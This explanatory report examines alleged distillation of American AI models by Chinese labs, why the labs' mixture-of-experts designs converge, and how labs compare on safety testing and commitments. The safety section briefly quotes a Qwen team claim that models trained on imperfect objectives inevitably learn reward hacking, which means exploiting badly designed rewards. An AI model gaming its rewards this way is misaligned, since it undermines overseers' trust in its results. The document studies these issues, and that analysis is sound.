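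OpenAI was slower to accuse Moonshot. In February it had told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees were systematically harvesting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. But in a July interview its president, Greg Brockman, would not say whether K3 had learned from OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). OpenAI accused Moonshot on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

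OpenAI said that people associated with Moonshot were at the centre of a campaign in July to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the activity began at a low level on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI did not say how many requests succeeded, which models they targeted or how many users had links to Moonshot. The peak came a week after K3 launched, so the requests can't have contributed much to it. They could have helped with K3.1 Pro, which followed in November, but 16,000 requests are very few compared with the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot.

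### How China responded

Chinese officials have both denied the accusations and defended the practice. When the White House accused entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation campaigns in an April memo, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The US State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. The embassy had earlier said that Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and Beijing accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" in response.

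The two sides were closer in private talks. US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific. The White House also accepts that some distillation is legitimate. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that it plays "a vital role" in open innovation when developers use it to make smaller, more efficient models. He objected to large-scale, covert distillation aimed at proprietary technology.

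Moonshot has denied that K3 was a product of distillation. Shen reports that several AI researchers also criticised the American accusation, citing the lack of evidence and the fact that a model's output has no copyright. The copyright point is a fair objection to calling distillation theft, but it doesn't settle whether Moonshot did it. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, and a company can break those terms without breaking copyright law.

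### What Chinese documents show

Chinese researchers have often written in their own publications about distilling American models. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These sources don't depend on American companies' claims about their rivals.

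Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported in November 2024 that they had further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on 10,750 examples in two languages, which they made by selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with a smaller OpenAI model. Alibaba's researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan trained a small model to plan how several coding agents would work together, using plans written by GPT-4o.

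The datasets are small and the students are mostly smaller models, so we can learn little from these papers about K3 or DeepSeek V4. But they show that distillation was an ordinary method in Chinese universities and companies, and that researchers saw no need to hide it. The Shanghai team also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for a stronger lab's next breakthrough.

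The Chinese government encourages distillation in general terms. In January 2026, eight agencies published guidance supporting it for industrial uses, where factories need small, cheap models. Reuters found no written instruction to companies to distil American models. By November, Chinese developers were worried enough to ask the industry ministry what separated ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

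American intelligence and security agencies go much further. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory, which Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) summarises. The agencies said that the companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, according to Caixin Global (2026). But billions of tokens would be a small fraction of one percent of the data in a modern pretraining run. The figure is better evidence that distillation was widespread than that it was the core of the companies' strategy.

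### ByteDance's ban

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the only major Chinese lab that Anthropic has not accused. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told the company's AI researchers to avoid distilling rival models even if that meant giving up some short-term gains, according to The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports*. Zhang thought distillation hindered real long-term breakthroughs. Stan, citing The Information, dates the ban to 2023, years before the United States threatened sanctions.

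ByteDance had used OpenAI's models before that. The Verge reported in December 2023 that staff had relied on them to develop a ByteDance model, and OpenAI suspended the company's account. ByteDance said it had used GPT's output to annotate data early in the project and had removed it from its training data around mid-2023. That timing fits a ban from 2023, though the accounts of the ban come from unnamed insiders and are flattering to the company.

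If the ban held, ByteDance offers a rough comparison between labs that distilled American models and one that did not. Stan notes that several smaller Chinese rivals, all accused of distillation, have overtaken its models. ByteDance is one of China's richest technology companies, so it probably did not fall behind for lack of money. But a single company is a weak test, since its choice of projects or training methods may also explain the gap. ByteDance also makes models for its own consumer apps, which may need different skills from the coding and agent tasks on which its rivals compete.

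### Main cause or one of several?

An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the three offered a measurement of how much distillation contributed.

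The labs' behaviour gives the American view some support. They went to considerable trouble to get Claude's answers and greatly increased the volume in 2026, so they presumably found the answers useful. The campaigns focused on coding, tool use and long tasks for agents. These skills are slow to teach by reinforcement learning because each attempt can take hours, while another model's successful attempt gives the student model a complete solution at once. Anthropic says that its experiments produced significant gains in these areas with fewer exchanges than the labs collected, but it gives no figures.

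On the other hand, thousands of companies can get answers from Claude or GPT, and very few have built anything as good as K3. A lab also needs a strong base model and the computing power to train it. R1-Zero showed that a strong base model can learn to reason well without fine-tuning on worked solutions. Kratsios himself argued in April that companies relying on distilled abilities would be in trouble as American labs got better at stopping distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

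It may be impossible to say which cause was the main one, even with perfect information. If a good agent needs both a strong base model and good examples, removing either would do a lot of damage, and the two losses could add up to more than the whole gain. It is more useful to ask how much worse K3 would be without American answers. Moonshot could find out by repeating the last stages of training without them, but no accused lab has published such an experiment. The official's claim goes beyond the public evidence. The claim that distillation was "only one factor" is easier to defend, but it could still have been a large one, especially for coding and agent work.

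### What a model's answers reveal about its origins

The best-known sign of distillation is a model giving another model's name as its own. Users noticed in January 2026 that Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. After Moonshot AI launched K3, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed the model's answers statistically and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them.

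If Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, some of the answers users saw may have come from Claude. Since Moonshot released the weights in late July, researchers have been able to rule this out in their tests by running the model on their own computers.

A model can also pick up a wrong name for itself from the web. People have posted enormous numbers of chatbot conversations online, and any lab that trains on recent web pages will collect some. In December 2023 xAI's Grok refused a request by citing OpenAI's usage policy. An xAI engineer said that the web was full of ChatGPT's outputs and that xAI had collected some by accident. The same month, users who questioned Google's Gemini in Chinese found that it sometimes claimed to be Baidu's chatbot, and hardly anyone suspected Google of distilling Baidu. K3's mistake would be stronger evidence of distillation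 if Claude's name were still much rarer online than ChatGPT's, but Anthropic's coding tool adds the name to programmers' records of changes by default, so it now appears very often in public code.

Kun Li and colleagues tested 27 models in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) and found that seven (26%) misidentified themselves. After comparing the models' outputs, they concluded that the confusion came from hallucination, not from reuse of another company's model. A model trained on many conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT may do the same.

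Lee and colleagues tried to measure distillation directly in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025). They used adversarial prompts to make models contradict what they should know about their developer, and had a language model score how similar each model's answers were to GPT-4o's, from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 scored about 4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max 4.2, while ByteDance's Doubao scored 3.7 and Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 3.6. Overall, Claude, Gemini and Doubao showed the fewest signs of distillation. Doubao's result is consistent with the reports of a ban, which came out well after it. However, a high similarity score doesn't show that a model was distilled from GPT-4o, because its developer could instead have hired people to write answers in the same helpful, well-organised style.

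Models often give similar answers even when they have no known connection. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots, each with many good answers. They had each model answer 100 of these questions 50 times each, with settings that allow a lot of variety. They then converted the answers to vectors and measured how closely the vectors pointed in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum.

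The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with GPT-4o, so its answers were almost as close to an American model's as to a Chinese one's. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all of the 1,250 answers fell into two groups, a larger one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver. The researchers could not identify the cause because most labs keep their training data secret, but they suggested shared data sources and contamination with AI-written text. Distillation could also explain the similarity, but so could human writing in the training data, since people have compared time to a river for more than two thousand years.

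Shared mistakes look like better evidence, because a question has more wrong answers than right ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice results, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, random mistakes would match 33% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated mistakes even when their developers and architectures differed.

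That last result makes it risky to infer copying from shared errors. As models improve, they stop making careless mistakes, and the questions they still miss tend to have one very tempting wrong answer. Some apparent errors also come from mistakes in the test. A separate check of MMLU estimated that 6.5% of its questions were flawed, for example because the answer key was incorrect. For a model that scores 90%, such questions could make up much of the remaining 10%, and two good models would then give the same answer and be marked wrong because both were right.

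A developer could get much stronger evidence by marking the teacher's outputs in advance. A watermark slightly changes the probabilities with which a model picks its words, in a secret pattern readers don't notice. In 2024 researchers at Meta showed that a student picks up traces of this pattern. They could detect the traces with a false-alarm probability below one in 100,000, even when only 5% of the student's training text was watermarked. Because K3's weights are open, a company could run this kind of test on it without Moonshot's cooperation. No American lab has published such a test. A lab that ran one would still have to show that the student hadn't picked up the marked text from the web, perhaps by using a different pattern in outputs sent to accounts it already suspected.

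### Distillation among American developers

American developers have learned from one another's models too. In 2023 researchers at Stanford trained Alpaca, a small chatbot based on Meta's first Llama model, on 52,000 examples they had generated with an OpenAI model for less than $500. The Information reported the same year that a Google researcher had warned managers about using ChatGPT conversations from a public website to train Bard, the company's chatbot at the time. Google denied that Bard was trained on any ChatGPT data.

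Some companies have permission to distill another developer's models. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, trained its small Orca model in 2023 on explanations from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Open weights make permission easier to get. They also make distillation more effective, because the student's developer can see the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta had used Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen in training a new model.

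Outsiders know much less about distillation between the closed American labs. The labs' terms forbid it, but they are less likely to publicly accuse one another than a Chinese rival, and the US government has no comparable reason to investigate. The published cases do show that American and Chinese companies have distilled each other's models. If Meta and Alibaba both trained models on OpenAI's answers, those models may write and reason alike even if neither company copied the other.

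## Would hardware and cost have produced the same designs anyway?

Distillation can't explain why American and Chinese architectures are similar, but shared costs might. A lab with a training budget of C operations has to choose an architecture a and a number of training tokens D. If the architecture needs M(a) operations per token, the lab's problem is to

minimise L(a, D), subject to M(a) × D = C

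where L is the model's error in predicting text. Labs in both countries train transformers on much the same public text, mostly on Nvidia chips. If their budgets are similar too, they face nearly the same problem, and even labs that never read each other's papers should find similar answers. But this argument works only if the chips really are similar and the best design is clearly better than the alternatives. Neither condition fully holds.

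### Arithmetic, memory and communication

One of the main limits chips place on a design is how much arithmetic they can do per second. Mixture-of-experts eases this limit by leaving most parameters unused on each token.

When a model writes its answers, memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads stored numbers, is often a tighter limit than arithmetic. Amazon's Ergo uses 55 billion weights per token, or 55 gigabytes at eight bits each. At the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, reading them would take about 16 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take about 0.1. A server can read the weights once for many users, but it must read each conversation's KV cache separately. Compressed, windowed and linear attention all leave less cache to read. Multi-token prediction lets the model check several tokens each time it reads the weights.

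Communication between chips matters because a large model's experts don't fit on one chip. DeepSeek V3 represents each token as 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes at 16 bits. Sending eight copies to the experts and eight results back, in each of 58 layers, moves about 13 megabytes per token. To limit this traffic, DeepSeek let each token go to at most four servers. According to Li's survey of mixture-of-experts designs, DeepSeek-V2 ran its shared experts while this traffic was under way, and Snowflake's Arctic model had a similar arrangement. AMD's Instella-MoE goes further by starting the next layer's attention before the routed experts' results arrive.

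These limits better explain what labs are trying to save than how they save it. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example, have each chosen a different way to shrink the cache.

### How flat is the optimum?

In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group tested mixture-of-experts settings by training more than 300 small models, with up to 28 billion parameters, that differed only in a few choices. They measured efficiency leverage, which is the computation a dense model needs to reach a given error divided by the computation a mixture-of-experts model needs to reach the same error.

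In the paper's tests, sparser models always did better, down to the lowest share of active experts tested, 0.8%. Expert size had an optimum, at a granularity of 8 to 12. The paper defines granularity as twice the length of a token's vector divided by the width of an expert, so a higher number means smaller experts. Leverage changes little near this optimum. For a model with 3.1% of its experts active and a training budget of 10²² operations, the paper's fitted formula gives a leverage of about 7.2 anywhere between granularity 8 and 16, and 6.5 at granularity 4. (This assumes base-10 logarithms for computation and base-2 for granularity, which reproduce the paper's own prediction of just over 7.) DeepSeek V3, with a granularity of 7, therefore loses almost no leverage.

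Ant Group then trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters and compared it with a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, trained on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model averaged 45.5 across the benchmarks and the dense model 44.0. But the sparse model scored 12 points lower on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, so models that predict text equally well can still differ on particular tasks.

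*Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) was a larger but lower-budget study at two American universities. It trained more than 2,000 models with up to 6.6 billion total parameters and varied the number of experts separately from their size. It found, as Ant Group had, that adding experts helps, even when the total expert parameters are 128 times the active ones. But its results on expert size differed from Ant Group's. For models with 50 million active parameters, the best expert was a quarter to a half as wide as a dense network, which is a granularity of 1 to 2 on Ant Group's scale if the dense network has the usual width. For models with 300 million, it was an eighth as wide or less, a granularity of at least 4. Because the best experts were relatively narrower in larger models, the disagreement may shrink at the scale of real flagships.

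The two studies also differ on shared experts. Ant Group recommends one, while Li and colleagues found that adding one made no difference or did slight harm. The effect is small either way, which is consistent with labs choosing differently. Ergo has a shared expert, but Meta's Muse Spark Open doesn't.

In China, Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) trained more than 670 models for *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, varying the whole network, including its width and depth. Error hardly changed when the ratio of total to active parameters was between 18 and 25. DeepSeek V3 (18), Muse Spark Open (19), Ergo (20) and Marin's model (24) fall in this range, but Nemotron 3 Ultra (10), Kimi K3 (27), DeepSeek V4 (33) and Inkling 2 Small (35) don't. The range may not apply to every design, because every model in the study had 288 experts and used eight per token,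 so the ratio could rise only if the expert layers took up a larger share of the network.

The study's more useful result is that, as the training budget grew, a wider range of lengths for the token's vector kept error within 0.1% of the minimum. The exact shape therefore seems to matter less in larger models, and engineers can then choose a convenient length with almost no increase in error. However, the largest budget in the study was 3 × 10²⁰ operations, about a ten-thousandth of what Moonshot used for Kimi K2, and the trend may not continue that far.

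If many designs are almost equally good, hardware and cost constraints can explain why labs choose similar designs, but not why they choose the same one. These constraints are a good reason for Ergo and Hy4 to use only a small share of their parameters per token (5.0% and 6.4%), but a much weaker reason for both to use eight of 256 experts plus one shared expert. Hardware narrows the choice somewhat, since labs prefer expert counts that divide evenly among chips. But recent models have also used 128, 384, 512 and 896 experts, which are all multiples of 128 too.

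In one clear case, a constraint probably led two groups to the same discovery. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek's fixed-step method of balancing experts could damage models with 512 or more experts because the steps were too coarse. Moonshot replaced the method for K3 because of the same problem. The study appeared in May 2026, two months before K3's launch, so Moonshot had probably found the problem already.

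### How export controls changed the chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but the features it restricts have changed. Nvidia responded by making weaker versions of its chips for the Chinese market. The table compares them with the standard versions.

| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic, trillion operations per second | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | Links within a server, gigabytes per second | Legal sale to China |
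|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 900 | no |
| H800 | 989 | 3.35 | 400 | until October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 900 | restricted in April 2025, later allowed again |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 900 | easier to license since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 2,250 | about 8 | 1,800 | no |

On these measures, the H800 differs from the H100 only in its slower links within a server. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and sent each token to at most four servers, but that limit reduced traffic between servers, where the H800 is no slower than the H100. DeepSeek also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processor cores to move data, but those cores handled traffic both within and between servers. V3's design is therefore only weak evidence that export controls shaped Chinese models.

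The H20 has nearly the opposite problem. It can perform only 37 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, compared with 295 for the H800. DeepSeek V3's MLA performs about 240 operations on each byte of its cache, because 128 attention heads share every stored vector. That suits the H800, but on an H20 the arithmetic takes about six times as long as the reading. If the H20 had determined Chinese designs, labs would probably have moved away from MLA. Most kept it, although Moonshot halved the number of heads in Kimi K2, which halved this arithmetic.

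Huawei's Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Huawei had engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters to develop the next generation. Most Chinese companies still preferred Nvidia for training but increasingly used Chinese chips to answer users' requests. Meituan is an exception, and says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on its own specialised chips, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026). Its large November 2026 model still has MLA, sparse attention and hundreds of small experts. If Meituan trained that model on the same chips, different hardware hasn't led to a very different network.

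Chinese labs have also found ways to use American chips they can't import. The Irish Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training in South-East Asian data centres, which was legal because non-Chinese companies owned the buildings and rented out the computing power. DeepSeek trained in China, on Nvidia chips it had bought before the bans.

By 2026 several labs were probably using Blackwell chips. Before training, a model's weights are set to random numbers, and their arrangement depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Training leaves a few of these numbers almost unchanged, and the research group Unemployment Labs looked for traces of them. Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, matched Blackwell chips. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of numbers tested in V4-Flash, 445 of them exactly, according to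 Soha. An H100 could not reproduce them. *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026), in the Financial Express, reported that the method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

The traces show only which chips created the starting weights. A lab could have moved the model to other chips for training, but it would have had little reason to. The assumption of similar hardware therefore seems sounder for V4 and K3 than the export rules alone would suggest, though The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) notes that the findings don't establish where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. The newest models tested from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun matched the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800.

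The US export rules of November 2026 could separate the two countries' hardware again. In May, the Commerce Department moved to stop chip shipments to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments*. From 16 November, the rules also cover rented computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres already over that limit have 90 days to get a licence. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also face new licence requirements.

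The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, that many chips would take nearly four months to train a model like Kimi K2 and more than two years to complete the largest Chinese training runs so far. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that rented foreign capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. If the US government grants few licences, Chinese labs will have much more reason to design models for Huawei's chips. The rule is too recent to have affected any model already released.

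### Did scarcity drive the efficiency work?

American labs have better access to chips than Chinese labs, but they have adopted similar methods to make their models efficient. The chip shortage, which many people credit for Chinese labs' interest in efficiency, may partly explain DeepSeek's, but even a company that can buy as many chips as it wants would rather serve twice as many customers with them. Inkling 2 Small uses 2.9% of its parameters per token, slightly less than DeepSeek V4. Nvidia, which makes the chips, developed LatentMoE to reduce communication, and its Nemotron 3 Ultra needs less cache than Kimi K3. Google's work on sparse experts dates from 2017, five years before the first chip export controls.

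Chip scarcity didn't make every Chinese lab economise on cache memory either. Tencent's model of April 2026 used ordinary grouped-query attention in all 80 layers, according to Raschka's gallery, and stored 320 KiB per token. A text of 262,144 tokens would need 80 GiB of cache, more than twice what Kimi K3.1 Pro needs for a text four times as long. DeepSeek sharply reduced its cache in V4, when it apparently had better chips than before, though it may still have had too few of them.

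The chip shortage probably made efficiency work worthwhile sooner in China and made labs there quicker to use it in large models. Chinese labs may also have invented some methods, such as small experts and sparse attention, because chips were scarce, and American labs may then have adopted them because they were cheaper. But scarcity wasn't necessary for invention, since multi-token prediction, Muon, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet came from American research.

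### Models from other countries

Models from elsewhere mostly look like American and Chinese ones, though they should look different if the rivalry between the two countries caused the similarity. The table shows four models from other countries, based on Raschka's gallery and SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

| Model | Country | Total / active parameters | Active share | Experts per token (routed + shared) | Attention |
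|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 1T / 52B | 5.2% | not listed | MLA with modified DeepSeek Sparse Attention |
| Upstage's Solar Open 2 | South Korea | 250B / 15B | 6.0% | 8 of 320 + 1 | 36 Kimi Delta Attention layers, 12 GQA |
| SK Telecom's A.X K2 | South Korea | 688B / 33B | 4.8% | 8 of 256 + 1 | MLA with DeepSeek Sparse Attention |
| Aleph Alpha's October model | Germany | 78B / 3.5B | 4.4% | 6 of 384 + 1 | 40 sliding-window layers, 10 global GQA |

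All four models use between 4% and 6% of their parameters per token, although the largest is 13 times the size of the smallest. Their attention mechanisms vary much more. Mistral and SK Telecom use DeepSeek's methods, Upstage uses Moonshot's, and Aleph Alpha's model is closer to those of Meta and Google. None of these companies faces the chip restrictions that apply to Chinese buyers, so the similarity of their models is evidence against explanations that depend on export controls or on espionage between the United States and China.

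SK Telecom had 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips for about 70 days and chose A.X K2's size to fit that computing budget. It picked 256 experts partly because the number is a power of two and a multiple of 128, which makes the experts easier to divide among chips. These are the reasons one would expect if constraints determined the design. They don't show that developers found these designs independently, however, and A.X K2 makes that particularly doubtful.

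But A.X K2 also shares four sizes with DeepSeek V3: 61 layers, vectors of 7,168 numbers, experts 2,048 wide and a dense layer 18,432 wide. There is no obvious hardware reason for 61 layers, because 61 is a prime number and the layers can't be divided evenly among chips. The model has 64 attention heads, like Kimi K2, and SK Telecom cites Kimi K2's results for that choice. SK Telecom probably kept some of these sizes from its own previous model, since it says the main change in scale was from 192 experts to 256, but that doesn't explain why the previous model had them.

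Copying can also be a sensible response to cost. Testing another width at full scale would be expensive, and would gain little if nearby widths work about equally well. Labs also have reason to reuse DeepSeek's sizes because engineers have already tuned software for them. Even SK Telecom's calculations relied partly on Ant Group's scaling laws, which guided its design. When labs learn about their constraints from one another's papers, evidence from a third country can't cleanly separate the effects of constraint from those of imitation.

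### Competition and imitation

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz offered a theory in which both matter. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that competition makes rivals more alike, because states may suffer if they fall behind in security and so copy the military innovations of the most capable states. He drew on economics, where firms that ignore a cheaper method risk going out of business.

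Waltz's claim explains why AI companies that want to beat each other, or governments that want independence, would adopt a rival's design. The South Korean government supported A.X K2 to reduce dependence on foreign AI, and the result closely resembles a Chinese model. But the theory predicts similarity mainly in features that affect who wins, so it can explain the spread of sparse experts better than the shared choice of 61 layers. It also predicts that labs will copy the strongest competitor, but many have copied DeepSeek's architecture, partly because the leading American companies keep their designs secret.

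In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that coercive, mimetic and normative pressures can make organisations alike for reasons other than efficiency. Coercive pressure comes from governments or other organisations on which a company depends. In AI architecture, it has mostly favoured different designs, because export controls gave Chinese and American labs different chips.

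Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others that seem successful when they are unsure what works. This fits the flat optimum well, because a lab that can't afford to test every width, and loses little by choosing any reasonable one, may as well use the numbers from a model that worked. Unlike competition, mimetic pressure can spread details that bring no advantage. It should also weaken when experiments become cheap enough for labs to test alternatives themselves.

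Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same methods and carry them from one employer to another. AI researchers in both countries read the same papers, use much of the same software and judge designs by similar experiments. This could make labs alike even if none of them set out to copy a particular rival. These shared methods also affect which designs researchers consider. All three scaling-law studies compared versions of the transformer, so none could have found a better design outside that family.

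## Do American and Chinese labs take similar risks with similar models?

Two labs that build nearly the same network still have to decide separately how to test it and who may use it. Outsiders can observe many of these decisions, which makes them a better measure of risk-taking than what executives say about safety. Five choices matter most:

- testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks;
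- publishing the results;
- committing in advance to conditions under which the lab would stop;
- protecting the weights from theft;
- releasing weights, which nobody can recall once others have downloaded them.

American and Chinese models pose similar hazards because they are built with similar technology. Reinforcement learning on long coding tasks teaches a model to find faults in software, a skill both attackers and defenders need. It also teaches models to exploit badly designed rewards, which researchers call reward hacking. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, quotes a June 2026 paper in which Alibaba's Qwen team calls reward hacking "not a bug that can be patched but an inevitable consequence" of training hard on an imperfect objective.

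But labs using the same technology can handle these hazards differently, and one company can change its mind, as Meta did about releasing Muse Spark's weights.

### Tests, results and promises to stop

The fullest comparison of labs is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June.

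All five American companies in the index had published tests of biological and cyber capabilities. Anthropic asked nine biology experts and two chemistry experts to find out how far Claude Opus 4.7 could help with known weapons. They found it good at combining published research but weak when a task needed a new approach. Anthropic also tested versions without the training to refuse harmful requests, because refusals can hide what a model can do. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" but below "Critical" in both areas, and the American and British governments ran their own tests. Google found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the capability level the company treats as critical. xAI published benchmark scores for Grok 4.1 without giving the model a risk rating.

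The index found no comparable tests for DeepSeek V4 or Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Max. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software, but did not report this as part of a risk assessment. DeepSeek's V4 model card (2026) describes the architecture, licence and training data but contains no safety results.

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the companies had published model-specific safety results for 31 of the models, and for only nine by launch. These counts are hard to interpret because there is no matching American count and a developer has less reason to test every minor version. SemiAnalysis' more telling finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier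 text model with published tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

The table adds Moonshot, which the index doesn't cover. Scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Lab | Country | Published safety framework | Published tests of biological and cyber risk | Flagship weights | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | yes | yes (Opus 4.7) | closed | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | US | yes | yes (GPT-5.5) | closed | 2.28 |
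| Google DeepMind | US | yes | yes (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | closed | 2.01 |
| Meta | US | yes | yes (Muse Spark) | closed in April 2026, open version in October | 1.32 |
| xAI | US | yes | yes, without a risk rating (Grok 4.1) | closed | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | China | no | no (GLM-5) | open up to GLM-5.3 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | China | no | no (Qwen3.5 Max) | newest flagship closed | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | China | no | no (V4) | open | 0.47 |
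| Moonshot | China | not graded | no full set (Kimi K3) | open | not graded |

The American frameworks set out which capabilities would trigger stronger safeguards, but the companies have weakened their promises to stop. According to the index, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI can relax its requirements if rivals behave differently, and its leadership can overrule its safety advisory group. Google DeepMind and Meta also retreated from earlier pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable replacement. American and Chinese labs have therefore become more alike in this respect, mainly because the American labs gave up commitments that the Chinese labs had never made.

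Nobody outside the companies can compare how well they protect their model weights. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade this because companies disclose too little. Theft is a smaller concern for a lab that soon publishes its weights, although a thief could still take an unreleased model.

### Company or country?

The five American companies in the index average 1.78, and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. But the American scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, a spread about twice the gap between the averages, while the Chinese scores range from 0.47 to 0.88. Country accounts for about 43% of the variation among the eight companies. That share rises to 74% without xAI, which scored below Z.ai and Alibaba. With so few companies, the answer depends heavily on whether one considers xAI a typical American lab.

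In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers praised several Chinese practices that domestic rules require. But the index rewards disclosure, which puts Chinese companies at a disadvantage. Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't return its survey. Its indicators include whistleblowing policies, voluntary reports to the G7 and support for a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute acknowledges that a fair comparison is difficult, because American companies tend to publish voluntary commitments while Chinese ones often follow draft rules and government standards.

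The gap is smaller when reviewers look at how models behave. In the Current Harms section of the 2026 index, which relies largely on safety benchmarks and reported incidents, Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C-, ahead of Meta (D-) and xAI (F). Anthropic still led with a B-.

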